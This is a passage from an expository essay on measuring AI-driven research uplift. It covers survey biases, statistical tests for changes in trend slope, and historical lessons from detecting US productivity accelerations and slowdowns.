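In the last column, the reported figure grows by 23 percent, then 38 percent, then 55 percent. The true growth was fast and steady, but an analyst would conclude from these figures that it was slow and speeding up. A constant bias factor cancels out of the growth rate of uplift itself, but not out of the growth rate of uplift minus one. Dividing the uplifts of 1.25 and 4 from Anthropic's surveys by the factor of 1.5 gives about 0.83 and 2.7. Uplift still rises 3.2-fold, but uplift minus one starts below zero and so has no doubling time.

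The forecast date also depends on the starting level, because the target is a level of 20. With the same doubling time, starting from the staff's figure of 4 instead of Kokotajlo's 2 would bring the Automated Coder forecast forward by eight months.

All of this assumes that the bias stays constant, which it may not. If staff grow more enthusiastic, the growth in their exaggeration adds to the growth in the real gain:

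**reported doublings = true doublings + doublings of the exaggeration**

The surveys show about 3.6 doublings in seven months, or one about every two months. If staff exaggerated the gain three times as much at the end as at the beginning, that accounts for 1.6 of the doublings, and the true doubling time is 3.5 months. Their exaggeration would have had to grow twelvefold to explain the whole rise, which is hard to believe. A smaller increase is quite plausible, especially since people who have just received a new model tend to think of the tasks it sped up most and have not yet noticed what now slows them down.

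A change in tasks can produce the same rise even if staff don't exaggerate. Suppose staff spend one hour of a 40-hour week on AI-built extras like the academic's website, and seven months later they spend four. If they answer truthfully, their reported speedup rises from 1.7 to 3.9, so uplift minus one quadruples, doubling every 3.5 months. Yet the value of their work may hardly have changed. Lifland and colleagues say that the trend holds unless the bias has been increasing significantly, but in this example, changing how staff spend three hours a week is enough to produce the trend.

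The respondents also changed, from heavy users in the November survey to research staff more broadly in the March poll, which probably made the rise look smaller than it was. A shift toward heavy users would exaggerate a rise. If enthusiasts report an uplift of 4 and everyone else reports 1.5, the mean is 2 when enthusiasts are a fifth of the sample and 3 when they are three-fifths. The average gain (uplift minus one) doubles even though no one's estimate has changed. The workforce is also changing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior technical positions have become a smaller share of the company's hiring. The study also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so new hires cannot explain all of the increase.

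Other estimates also suggest that uplift is growing quickly, though they disagree about its level. Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that coding models were speeding up work by perhaps 15 to 20 percent in total, compared with 5 percent six months earlier. That is far below what Anthropic's staff reported that month, but it implies a doubling time of three to four months. Greenblatt's guesses of 1.3 for Opus 4.5 and 1.55 for Mythos Preview imply a doubling time of about five months. These estimates are opinions, and they aren't independent, because all these people follow the same surveys and discuss them with one another.

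METR's survey gives a slower trend. METR asked the same people the same question about three dates, so changes in wording or respondents can't explain the trend. The median estimate of the value uplift was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, so uplift minus one doubled in about seven months. The March 2025 estimate relies on respondents' memory, and METR hopes to survey the same participants again. Respondents forecast 2.5 for March 2027, which implies a doubling time of about 20 months. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, a seven-month doubling time would put the Automated Coder in early 2029, and a 20-month one in 2033.

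## Testing a short, noisy series for a change in slope

Estimates of how quickly AI uplift doubles range from two to 20 months, and most come from a line through two or three points. With a dozen or more readings, an analyst can test whether the slope has changed. Economists developed many of these tests, but climate scientists have recently argued over them most. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, notes that researchers found a recent speedup in global warming undetectable and then, soon after, significant, using nearly the same temperature record. Part of the disagreement came from the choice of test, and anyone checking a capability index or a code count for acceleration has to make the same choice.

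### The broken-line regression

Let y be the metric, in log units if it grows by a multiple, and suppose the process behind it may have changed at time τ. The broken-line regression is

y = a + b·t + γ·D + δ·(t − τ)·D + e

where D is 0 up to time τ and 1 afterward. The coefficient a is the level at time zero and b is the old slope. The level shift γ is the height of any jump at τ. The slope change δ is the difference between the new slope and the old one, so the new slope is b + δ. The last term, e, is noise.

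In the earlier eight-quarter example, b is 2 points a quarter and τ is quarter 4. The one-time improvement has γ = 3 and δ = 0, while the doubled pace has γ = 0 and δ = 2.

An analyst who fits only a level shift or only a slope change will mistake one kind of change for the other. Fitting only a slope change to the one-time improvement, with the old trend held at 2 points a quarter, gives an estimate of 1 for δ, so the pace seems to have risen by half when it has not changed. Fitting only a level shift to the doubled pace gives a jump of 5 points and no acceleration.

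Even with a long record, allowing the fitted line to jump where its slope changes can shift the estimated date of that change. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) fits lines with and without jumps to four global temperature records that begin in the nineteenth century. When the lines had to meet, the estimated change in warming rate came between 1967 and 1973, depending on the record, but when they could jump, it came in 1963 in all four. Beaulieu and colleagues consider lines that meet more realistic for the planet's average temperature, but AI capabilities can jump because one new training method can lift scores in a single release.

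### Testing a date chosen in advance

If the analyst knows when the change would have happened, the standard tool is a test that the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960. The analyst fits one line to the whole series, then separate lines before and after the date, and adds up the squared errors in each case. If these sums are S₀ for one line and S₁ for two, the test statistic is

F = [(S₀ − S₁)/2] / [S₁/(n − 4)]

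where n is the number of readings. The 2 counts the extra coefficients (γ and δ), and the 4 counts all the coefficients in the broken-line model. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a drop in squared error is not evidence of a break unless it is larger than luck would usually produce.

Suppose there are 20 readings, with S₀ = 180 and S₁ = 120. Then F = (60/2)/(120/16) = 4.0. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 3.63 only 5 percent of the time, so the result is significant at the 5 percent level. To test for a slope change alone, the analyst divides the estimate of δ by its standard error and checks whether this t-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2.

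Both tests assume that the analyst chose the date without looking at the data. The launch date of a new coding agent meets this assumption if the analyst wrote it down beforehand, but not if the analyst picked it from a dozen tool launches that year because it lined up best with a bend in the chart.

### Searching for the date

Analysts usually don't know when the slope might have changed, so they try every possible date and keep the one that fits best. This makes ordinary p-values too small, because a noisy series nearly always appears to bend somewhere by chance. If an analyst ran 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level on data with no change, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Tests at neighboring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent.

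Andrews (1993), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, worked out how to correct for the search. The analyst takes the largest statistic over all candidate dates, called the supremum, and compares it with the largest value that luck would produce over the same dates. The usual statistical tables do not apply, because the date is a parameter that exists only if something changed. Andrews (2003) later published more accurate thresholds, including these for the 5 percent level:

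| Dates searched | One coefficient may change | Two coefficients may change |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint only | 3.79 | 5.97 |
| Middle 50% of the series | 7.87 | 10.78 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 |

These thresholds apply to F multiplied by the number of coefficients that may change. For the 20 readings above, this product is 2 × 4.0 = 8.0, which is significant if the break date was fixed in advance but not if it was found by searching the middle 70 percent of the series. If only one coefficient may change, the t-statistic has to reach almost 3 after such a search, compared with about 2 for a date fixed in advance.

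The search leaves out both ends of the series because estimating the slopes takes several readings on each side of a possible change. In a three-year record, leaving out 15 percent at each end means the search cannot place a change in the latest five months, often the period decision makers care about most. Retesting whenever a new reading arrives is also a form of search and calls for sequential methods.

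Andrews's thresholds are for long series whose explanatory variables do not trend, so they are only a rough guide for a short series with a time trend. Simulating the threshold is safer. Beaulieu and colleagues generated 100,000 artificial temperature series for 1970–2023 with a constant warming rate and realistic noise, and recorded the largest t-statistic for a change in slope in each. Those values gave a threshold of 3.11, compared with 2.01 for a date fixed in advance. In the real data the largest value was 1.53, for a change in 2012, even though the estimated warming rate was 53 percent higher after that year than before.

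They also tested for changes in both directions. Testing only for a speedup lowers the threshold for detecting one, but an analyst who chooses that test because the data appear to speed up is using the same evidence twice.

### Several breaks

The slope of a series may change more than once. In 1998 Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several break dates. For each number of breaks, the analyst finds the dates that give the smallest total squared error, then tests whether adding one more break reduces the error by more than chance would. Short series allow few breaks. If each segment needs at least five readings, a series of 18 can have at most two.

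Another approach is to charge a penalty for each parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = −2 ln L + p ln n

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, p is the number of parameters and n is the number of readings. The analyst picks the model with the lowest BIC. With normally distributed noise, the drop from S₀ = 180 to S₁ = 120 lowers the first term by 20 × ln(180/120) = 8.1. A break at an unknown date adds three parameters (the jump, the slope change and the date), which cost 3 × ln 20 = 9.0. The single line therefore has the lower BIC. If the analyst had known the date, the penalty would have been only 6.0 and the broken line would have won. *Change point detection in ERA5 ground temperature time series* (2025) rejected a break between 1970 and 2024 on this criterion, because one straight line had a lower BIC than two joined ones.

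Checking every possible set of breaks is practical only for a short series. A laptop can quickly check the 131,072 possible sets for 18 readings, but 1,000 days of logs have more than 10³⁰⁰. *Optimal detection of changepoints with a linear computational cost* (2011) introduced an algorithm called PELT, which finds the exact best set without checking them all. For each date in turn, PELT stores the lowest total of fitting error and break penalties for the data so far. To find that total, it considers each remaining earlier date as the place of the last break. If an earlier date's total is no lower than the stored one even before the penalty for that break is added, PELT discards that date, because no later data can make it the best choice.

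When breaks keep occurring as the record grows, PELT's computing time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the series, which makes it practical for daily counts of code or agent runs. *On Optimal Multiple Changepoint Algorithms for Large Data* (2014) notes that in the worst case the time grows with the square of the length. The breaks PELT finds are the best fit only for the noise model and penalty that the analyst chose, so they may be wrong if those choices are wrong.

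### How long a slope change takes to detect

Suppose an organization takes m readings a year, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and already knows the old trend well enough to subtract it. After the change, what remains is a possible jump plus a line whose slope is the slope change. The variance of a fitted slope is

σ² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where tᵢ are the times of the readings and t̄ is their average. After T years there are mT readings. Times spread evenly over T years have a variance of T²/12, so the sum is about mT × T²/12, and the variance of the slope is about

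12σ²/(mT³)

The cube appears because waiting longer adds readings and also spreads them over a longer period.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a slope change of size Δ at the 5 percent level, the analyst needs Δ to be about z = 2.8 standard errors. Of this, 1.96 is the threshold for significance and 0.84 is a margin for bad luck. Setting Δ equal to z standard errors and solving for T gives

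T = (12σ²z²/(mΔ²))^(1/3)

Take a capability index that speeds up by 14 points a year, with a new reading every two months (m = 6) and an illustrative σ of 3 points. Then

T = (12 × 9 × 7.84 / (6 × 196))^(1/3) = 0.72^(1/3) ≈ 0.90 years

If the analyst can rule out a jump, the new line must start on the old trend at the date of the change. Time is then measured from that date instead of from the average date of the readings, and 3 replaces 12 in the formula. The wait falls to 0.18^(1/3), or about 0.56 years. With readings every two months, the analyst in practice needs six if a jump is possible and three if not.

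Wrongly ruling out a jump can make a one-time gain look like a speedup. Suppose a new model lifts the index by 3 points at once but doesn't change the pace of progress. After three readings, a line forced to start on the old trend would have an extra slope of 7.7 points a year, more than half the speedup the analyst is looking for.

The cube root limits how much any improvement in the data helps:

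| Assumptions | Years to detect, jump possible | Years to detect, no jump |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Twice as many readings | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Half the noise | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Half the slope change | 1.42 | 0.90 |
| Date unknown (t-threshold of 2.95) | 1.10 | 0.69 |

Doubling the number of readings shortens the wait by a fifth, while halving the noise shortens it by more than a third. A company would therefore gain more from making each score twice as precise than from scoring twice as many models.

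The old trend is also uncertain in practice. If the analyst estimates it from T₀ years of earlier data and allows for a jump, the variance of the slope change becomes

(12σ²/m) × (1/T³ + 1/T₀³)

With two years of data from before the change, the wait for an 80 percent chance of detection rises only from 0.90 to 0.92 years. With one year, it rises to about 1.4 years. With less than 0.9 years, the old slope is too uncertain for the chance of detection ever to reach 80 percent, however long the later record. A company that redefines a metric and cannot recalculate its history may therefore be unable to detect an acceleration that begins a few months after the redefinition.

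Environmental scientists use a version of the same formula to plan monitoring stations. In *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) estimate that with typical noise, a 1 percent annual trend in ultraviolet radiation takes 11.9 years to detect. Replacing the instrument halfway through, with an unknown shift in the readings, increases this to 18.9 years. The ratio of 1.59 is the cube root of four, the same as the ratio between the two versions of the formula above. Running both instruments side by side for a period recovers much of the lost precision, which is another reason for AI companies to overlap old and new definitions.

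A test may find no significant change in slope only because the record is too short. For one temperature series, Beaulieu and colleagues calculated that a change after 2012 would be detectable by 2023 only if it more than doubled the warming rate. By 2040, a 40 percent increase would be enough.

### Noise that persists

These detection times assume that each reading's error is independent of the last one. Often it is not. If a company has a good month because a large project went well, the next month may benefit too. The simplest model of this is

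eₜ = φeₜ₋₁ + uₜ

where u is fresh noise and φ, the autocorrelation, is the fraction of the last error that carries over. When φ is high, errors of the same sign follow one another and can look like a trend. Weatherhead and colleagues show that this multiplies the detection time by about [(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)]^(1/3). With φ = 0.5, the wait of 0.90 years becomes about 1.3.

The extreme case is a random walk, where φ = 1 and errors never fade. An example is a series that rises by one point or falls by one point each month, depending on a coin toss. It has no trend, but a lucky run in spring raises every later value, so its chart may well appear to show periods of growth and decline. If a straight line is fitted to a random walk with n readings, the slope varies roughly 1.2√n times as much as ordinary regression implies. With 16 readings that factor is about five, and more than half of such walks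 appear to have a significant trend. Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because the factor rises to 12 with 100 readings.

False breaks appear for the same reason. Nunes, Kuan and Newbold found in *Spurious Break* (1995) that an analyst who looks for a break in such a series tends to find one near the middle even when there is none, and Bai proved this in *A Note on Spurious Break* (1998). Nunes, Newbold and Kuan showed in *Spurious number of breaks* (1996) that BIC does not solve the problem, because it leads analysts to infer breaks in a random walk that has none.

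Some AI metrics behave more like random walks than others. A slow week for merged code has little effect on the metric a month later, but each new AI model builds on earlier ones, so a lucky discovery can permanently raise the best available score. Interpolating between models' scores makes the values even more dependent on each other. If an analyst turns 18 scores into three years of daily values, ordinary regression treats them as about 1,100 independent readings and gives a standard error nearly eight times too small.

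To show the danger of ignoring autocorrelation, Beaulieu and colleagues deliberately left it out of their model of one temperature series. They then found extra changes in 2000 and 2012, beyond the single one in the 1960s or 1970s. That model's errors were strongly correlated from year to year, which is the warning sign to check for after any such fit.

One remedy is to estimate φ along with the slopes, as Beaulieu and colleagues did in their main analysis. Another is to keep the ordinary slopes but calculate standard errors that allow for autocorrelation. These standard errors can still be too small. Vera-Valdés used standard errors of this kind with 672 months of temperature data and had to raise the threshold for the t-statistic from 1.96 to between 2.5 and 2.6.

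Simulation can also provide a threshold suited to the data. In *Testing Parameter Stability*, O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) report that Andrews's thresholds perform poorly when the explanatory variables are very persistent or the size of the noise changes. They report that the wild bootstrap works well in these cases. In its simplest form, the analyst fits a model without a break, randomly flips the signs of the model's errors to create thousands of artificial series, and records the largest test statistic in each. Vera-Valdés flipped the signs in blocks of ten months, which preserves much of the autocorrelation.

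If the series is a random walk around a trend, the analyst can test the change from one reading to the next instead of the level. This avoids most false breaks, but detection takes longer. In the earlier example, if the 3 points of noise accumulated, detecting a speedup of 14 points a year would take z²mσ²/Δ², or about 2.2 years, instead of 0.90.

The expected wait of one or two years therefore depends on φ, which a short record can hardly determine. Weatherhead and colleagues estimate that the trend in one ozone series would take 13.6 years to detect. If φ were estimated from only two years of monthly data, the uncertainty in φ alone would widen this to between 9 and 20 years. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, counts tests that distinguish random walks from broken trends among the field's major innovations and applies them to US productivity. These tests have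 little power on 18 readings.

Removing noise whose cause is known is a more productive remedy, and it is largely why the climate results changed. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* quotes the statistician Grant Foster, who used the same method as Beaulieu and colleagues but first subtracted the effects of natural influences such as El Niño. With one more year of data, Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf found an acceleration with over 98 percent confidence. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers their methods generally sound but notes that the subtraction is imperfect and their tests did not account for this.

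An AI company could similarly adjust for outages, holidays and growth in computing power before testing for a change. It should choose the adjustments before seeing which ones produce a break.

### Smooth curves and held-out data

A significant break test does not prove that anything happened on the estimated date. Vera-Valdés proves that if a trend speeds up smoothly, a break test will eventually reject the straight line and return a date, even though the slope never changed abruptly. A company that looks for an event in that month will probably find one, since AI companies launch new tools so often.

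A smooth acceleration and a sudden change in slope can look nearly identical within the data. Suppose an index speeds up smoothly from 8 to 22 points a year over three years. Two straight lines, with slopes of 11.5 and then 18.5 points a year, stay within 0.9 points of it. With noise of 3 points, nobody could tell which shape was right. But if both continue for two more years, the curve ends 17 points above the second line.

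The temperature record has the same problem. Vera-Valdés compared a quadratic curve, whose slope rises at a constant rate, with one whose slope rises at a decreasing rate. Both explained 88 to 91 percent of the variation in all five datasets. Extended to 2050, the quadratic gives 2.18 to 2.38°C of warming and the other curve gives 1.96 to 2.16°C.

A better test is to hide the latest readings, fit each shape to the rest, and compare the predictions with the hidden readings. Adding parameters does not automatically improve these predictions, as it does the fit to past data. To make fuller use of a short series, the analyst can start with the first few readings, predict the later ones, add one reading and repeat, as Epoch AI did with eight candidate curves for AI capabilities. In the example above, the two forecasts differ by 3 points after six months, which is no more than the noise in a single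 reading, and by almost 7 after a year. The analyst would therefore need about a year of held-out data to begin to distinguish the curve from the broken line.

This test can also reject a real break. With only three readings after the break, and allowing for a jump there, the standard error of the new slope is about 13 points a year, so a broken-line forecast could easily be worse than one from the old straight line even if the pace had changed. Successive forecasts also share most of their data, so a dozen good ones are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent ones.

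A failed forecast also doesn't identify what replaced the old trend, because one very high reading could be the start of a steeper trend, a jump or an unusual year. Beaulieu and colleagues fitted their model to temperatures up to 2022 and predicted 2023. The actual temperature was above the 95 percent prediction interval in all four records, yet they found no significant slope change when they included that year.

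### What a significant result shows

A statistically significant change in slope can still leave the size of the speedup very uncertain. If the estimated change is 14 points a year with a standard error of 5, the 95 percent interval runs from about 4 to 24. The company might hardly notice a change of 4 points a year, but with a change of 24 its safety reviews could quickly fall behind.

A statistically significant change in slope also doesn't identify its cause. Beaulieu and colleagues cite the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's definition of detection, which requires showing that a change occurred in a defined statistical sense but not explaining why. Lenssen adds that trustworthy forecasts of the warming rate depend on knowing what is driving the acceleration, which Foster and Rahmstorf did not address. In a capability index, AI help with research, a larger computing cluster or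 a change in the benchmark questions could each produce the same slope and p-value, but they would justify very different forecasts.

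## How earlier productivity accelerations were found and missed

Economists have tried to detect changes in the growth rate of American productivity for half a century, and they have usually been late. Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by 2.9 percent a year from 1947 to 1972 and by 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1996. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025), growth then returned to 2.9 percent for ten years before slowing to 1.6 percent. These changes are easy to see on a chart today, but policymakers in the 1970s took years to notice the first one. Many economists believe that policymakers set interest rates too low in the meantime, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

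### Computers and the missing gains

In 1987, the MIT economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies had been buying computers for years while productivity growth stayed low, a mismatch that became known as the Solow paradox. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, groups the explanations into three: statisticians might be missing the gains, people might have oversold computers, or the gains might be real but slow to arrive. He finds some truth in all three.

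The first explanation is plausible because statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If the index overstates inflation by one point a year, measured growth in output and productivity is about one point too low. In the 1990s a government-appointed commission estimated that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 points a year, which is a lot when productivity grows by only one or two percent. But an error of constant size lowers measured growth equally in every period, so it could explain why growth looked low but not why it fell around 1973.

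David therefore looked for errors that had grown. Construction, trade, finance and other services, where output is hard to measure, rose from about 50 to 60 percent of the private economy. Measured productivity in these sectors grew 1.4 points a year more slowly than elsewhere, but the shift toward them took only 0.13 points off total growth, less than 12 percent of the slowdown. New products were a more promising explanation. Statisticians added a new product to the price index only after it had sold widely, so they missed its steepest price cuts. Using a rough assumption about what shops stocked, David estimated that new products went from 9 to 46 percent of a typical supermarket's range between 1975 and 1992. This error probably grew, but nobody knew by how much.

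The second explanation rests on simple arithmetic. A type of equipment contributes to growth roughly in proportion to its share of national income. The economist Daniel Sichel estimated that from 1987 to 1993 the stock of computer hardware grew by 17 percent a year and that of software by 15 percent, but that they earned only 0.9 and 0.7 percent of national income. Their combined contribution was

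17 × 0.009 + 15 × 0.007 ≈ 0.26 points a year

People who expected computers to do more for growth had noticed how fast they were spreading but not how small a part of the economy they still were. Better data would not have corrected this mistake in reasoning. David objects that the calculation based on computers' small share of the economy explains why they did not do more for growth, but not why growth had collapsed.

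Computers also created work. By David's account, owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. Even writing a business letter now involved style sheets, file servers, backups and printer support.

### Electric factories and the productivity J-curve

The third explanation was David's own, which he based on the history of electricity. In a steam-powered factory, as History News Network recounts, the machines that needed the most power had to stand near the engine, even if that meant moving the product back and forth. The first owners to buy electric dynamos replaced the steam engine and left the rest of the factory alone, and productivity barely improved. The large gains came when companies built single-floor factories, arranged the machines in the order of production and gave each worker a separate motor. Workers then made more decisions, so they needed more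 training and different contracts.

Electrification took about half a century, from the last quarter of the nineteenth century, when factories began to use the dynamo, to the second quarter of the twentieth, when American industry completed the change. An economist who studied electric factories in 1900 could have measured their small gains correctly and still badly underestimated how much electricity would eventually raise productivity.

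People can use this argument to excuse any disappointing result, because a technology that will raise productivity in twenty years can look the same today as one that never will. David accepts that the gains are not guaranteed and that companies may spend years on approaches they later abandon. Looking for signs of redesign is more informative than simply waiting. In 1900, an observer could have looked for factories that had changed their layout and checked whether they were becoming more productive than the others.

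Redesigning work also distorts the statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that a major new technology requires large investments, such as training and reorganization, that national accounts mostly leave out. Measured productivity growth is too low while companies make these investments and too high when the investments pay off.

Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and redesign the company's work. Their wages count as a cost but the redesign does not count as output, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. In the third year they go back to production, and the new methods add 5 units a year, a 25 percent return on the 20 worker-years invested. Output rises from 90 to 105, and measured productivity jumps by 17 percent. The company's underlying efficiency never changed.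 Accounts that treated the redesign as an investment would have shown 100 units of output in each of the first two years and attributed the extra 5 units in the third to that investment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the hidden investments connected with computers would raise the level of US total factor productivity (output per unit of labor and capital combined) at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. This figure is hard to trust because nobody can observe these investments directly. Earlier researchers inferred them from the high stock market value of companies that used many computers, but investors may have overvalued those companies.

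The same distortion can occur inside an AI company. If engineers spend a quarter building tools for AI agents, the number of finished experiments may drop and then surge, and comparing the surge with the slump will overstate the gain. Recording the hours spent on tools would allow analysts to correct for this.

### The American acceleration of the 1990s

Official figures showed almost no sign that productivity was about to speed up. Government data released in May 1998 showed labor productivity growing by only 0.83 percent a year from 1988 to 1996, half a percentage point less than from 1972 to 1988, so the slowdown seemed to be getting worse. Those figures imply growth of about 1.2 percent a year from 1972 to 1996, but the Cleveland Fed's current figure for nearly the same years is 1.5 percent. The difference of about a third of a point comes from revisions and small differences in coverage,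 and it equals roughly a quarter of the acceleration that economists were trying to detect.

Even with accurate data, an analyst could miss the acceleration by averaging over too long a period. Plosser (1999) found that productivity grew more slowly from 1974 to 1999 than from 1951 to 1973 in every sector except manufacturing. But if growth rises by 1.5 percentage points in the last four years of a 26-year period, the average for the period rises by only 0.23 points. Although the comparison was a good test for a slowdown after 1973, it could easily miss a recent recovery.

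The optimists of the time mostly relied on other evidence. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, told Congress in July 1996 that new technology had fundamentally changed the American economy. Federal Reserve economists Carol Corrado and Lawrence Slifman judged productivity from profits and prices. If workers' productivity stagnates while their pay rises, a company has to raise its prices or accept lower profits. When neither happens, productivity is probably growing faster than the statistics show. The Federal Reserve held off on raising interest rates despite strong growth, and the decision turned out well.

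Part of the acceleration came from how statisticians counted computers. Suppose a manufacturer replaces a $2,000 computer with one twice as powerful at the same price. An ordinary price index records no change. A quality-adjusted, or hedonic, index estimates what buyers pay for each feature and records that the price has halved, so the new machine counts as twice as much output. This more accurate method greatly increased the measured productivity of computer makers, but statisticians made no similar adjustment for a bank that used the same computers to offer better service.

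That difference matters for the main dispute of the period. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University argued in 2000 that about half of the acceleration was a temporary effect of the boom and that much of the rest was confined to the industries that made information technology. If he was right, computers had done little to raise productivity in the industries that used them. David notes that this gap between the makers and users of computers may be partly a measurement artifact, because statisticians adjusted only the makers' output for quality. An AI company could create the same artifact if it measured its coding teams with a detailed new metric and everyone else with an old one.

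Gordon's point about the boom depends on how companies hire. When demand rises, a company first gets more out of its existing staff, because hiring and firing are expensive. If output rises by 4 percent and hours by only 1 percent, output per hour rises by about 3 percent, but the gain fades as hiring catches up. Analysts use past booms to estimate how much to subtract for this temporary gain, but the relationship between productivity and the business cycle can change. *Productivity Growth Dynamics, 1950-2023* (2024) finds that productivity growth rose and fell with the business cycle from 1950 to 1985 but not from 1986 to 2006. An analyst in 2000 who relied on the earlier booms would have subtracted too much.

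Stephen Oliner and Sichel, both then at the Federal Reserve, reached a more optimistic conclusion in 2000. They attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration to information technology and found that both the companies using it and those making it had contributed. Sichel had earlier called computers too small to matter much, but companies had since bought far more of them. This kind of growth accounting assumes, however, that computers earn a normal return, so it would have credited them with raising growth even if companies had wasted their money on them.

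Kevin Stiroh's comparison of industries answered Gordon better because it looked at what happened to the companies that bought the equipment. According to Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, Stiroh found that the acceleration had spread to other sectors through their investment in information technology, so it was unlikely to be just a boom or the success of one industry.

Hansen used break tests that allowed for a search over possible dates. The tests covered only durable goods manufacturing, a sector that includes computers. The R documentation for *durab* describes the series as monthly growth in industrial production per labor hour from March 1947 to April 2001. Hansen found a clear break around 1994 and weaker signs of breaks around 1963 and 1982.

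Hansen had about 650 monthly readings, far more data than any AI company has on its own research, but the paper still appeared seven years after the main break. Gordon agreed that productivity had sped up in this sector, so the result could not settle the dispute with him. Settling it required evidence from the whole economy.

### Three series instead of one

Productivity figures for the whole economy are very noisy. In *Tracking the New Economy*, Kahn and Rich (2003) reported that annualized growth in quarterly productivity had averaged 2.2 percent since World War II, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. They concluded that productivity data alone could not establish that the trend had changed in the 1990s.

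James Kahn and Robert Rich, then both at the New York Fed, therefore added two other series, pay per hour and consumption per hour worked. Economic theory implies that both should grow at the same rate as productivity over long periods. Employers can afford to raise pay permanently only if workers produce more, and households tend to spend more when they expect a rise in income to last. Temporary effects and measurement errors differ from series to series, so a change in all three is more likely than a change in one to be a change in the trend.

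In their model, each series i at time t is

Qᵢₜ = γᵢXₜ + λᵢxₜ + zᵢₜ

where Xₜ is the shared long-run trend, xₜ is the business cycle and zᵢₜ is noise specific to that series. The coefficients γᵢ and λᵢ measure how strongly each series responds to the trend and the cycle. A fourth series, hours worked, helps to identify the cycle. The trend can switch between a fast regime, with growth of about 2.9 percent a year, and a slow one, with about 1.3 percent. After each new quarter of data, the model recalculates the probability of being in each regime.

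A simplified calculation shows why the extra series help. Suppose an analyst uses productivity alone, the noise is independent from quarter to quarter, and growth comes in at exactly 2.9 percent. The odds in favor of the fast regime are then multiplied by

exp[(2.9 − 1.3) × (2.9 − 2.1) / 3.9²] ≈ 1.09

where 2.1 is the midpoint between the two regimes. Going from a 10 percent probability to 90 percent requires the odds to rise 81-fold, which would take 52 such quarters, or 13 years. If combining several series reduced the noise to 1.5 points, each quarter would multiply the odds by about 1.77, and the same change would take about two years.

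Kahn and Rich gave several estimates of how quickly their model would have detected the productivity acceleration of the 1990s. Their January 2003 draft said within two years, and the October version said within one quarter. For their November 2006 article, they tested the model on the figures as they had stood each August and found a preliminary sign within a year and a conclusive one within two. They could not run this test for 1996, because a change in the government's price indexes had temporarily made new data inconsistent with old data. Even two years would have been faster than most economists, who became convinced only when productivity kept growing through the 2001 recession.

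They also tried adding stock market data to the model, since the market should respond to good news first. This made the model's estimates more erratic, even those made in hindsight.

But Kahn and Rich had designed the model after the acceleration, knowing roughly when it had occurred, so the next change in trend was a harder test.

### The slowdown of the mid-2000s

Productivity growth fell again around 2004, and the model at first showed signs of it. From the third quarter of 2005, weak growth in pay raised the estimated probability of the slow regime, though it stayed below about 35 percent. Then the government revised its pay figures upward, and the probability fell below 5 percent. In November 2006, about two years into the slowdown as it is now dated, Kahn and Rich dismissed the warning as a "false alarm" and wrote that the trend was still strong.

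*The Productivity Slowdown Reaffirmed* (Kahn and Rich, 2011) describes how the government revised its data in mid-2007 and lowered its growth estimates for the previous three years. Between June and August, the model went from showing little sign of a slowdown to indicating a high probability that slow growth had begun in 2004. The delay was therefore about three years, and Kahn and Rich attribute it mainly to the revisions. The model's results became less certain again after 2009, when productivity seemed to have grown by more than 6 percent in a year. By June 2011 the probability of the slow-growth regime was only about 40 percent. Another set of revisions in August raised it to 90 percent.

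Bad data caused most of this, but faulty reasoning also contributed. Kahn and Rich's probability of below 5 percent made the result look too certain because they calculated it by taking the latest published figures as given, although one revision had just overturned the previous warning. They could have estimated how far past revisions had moved their result and reported a wider range. An AI company that keeps correcting its logs has the same problem and can adjust for it in the same way.

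The choice of dates can make the model's record look better than it was. The Cleveland Fed now places the slowdown in early 2005 and says the model detected it within about two years. It bases this on the data available each August. This leaves out the November 2006 reading, which showed no slowdown with high confidence and was the one that mattered to anyone making a decision that winter.

Other methods were not clearly faster. *Drift and Breaks in Labour Productivity*, which allowed the trend to change gradually, found that productivity growth had levelled off after the acceleration of the 1990s, but not that it had fallen. By the time Murray (2017) published *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?*, economists broadly agreed on a break in 2004. Murray puts productivity growth in the business sector at 3.22 percent a year before the break and 1.33 percent after.

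In *Okun's Law and Procyclical Productivity Fluctuations*, Gordon (2016) suggests that the surge of 2001 to 2004, the last years of the boom, may have been partly a "measurement illusion". Economists had accepted the acceleration largely because productivity held up in 2001, so some of the evidence that persuaded them may have been wrong.

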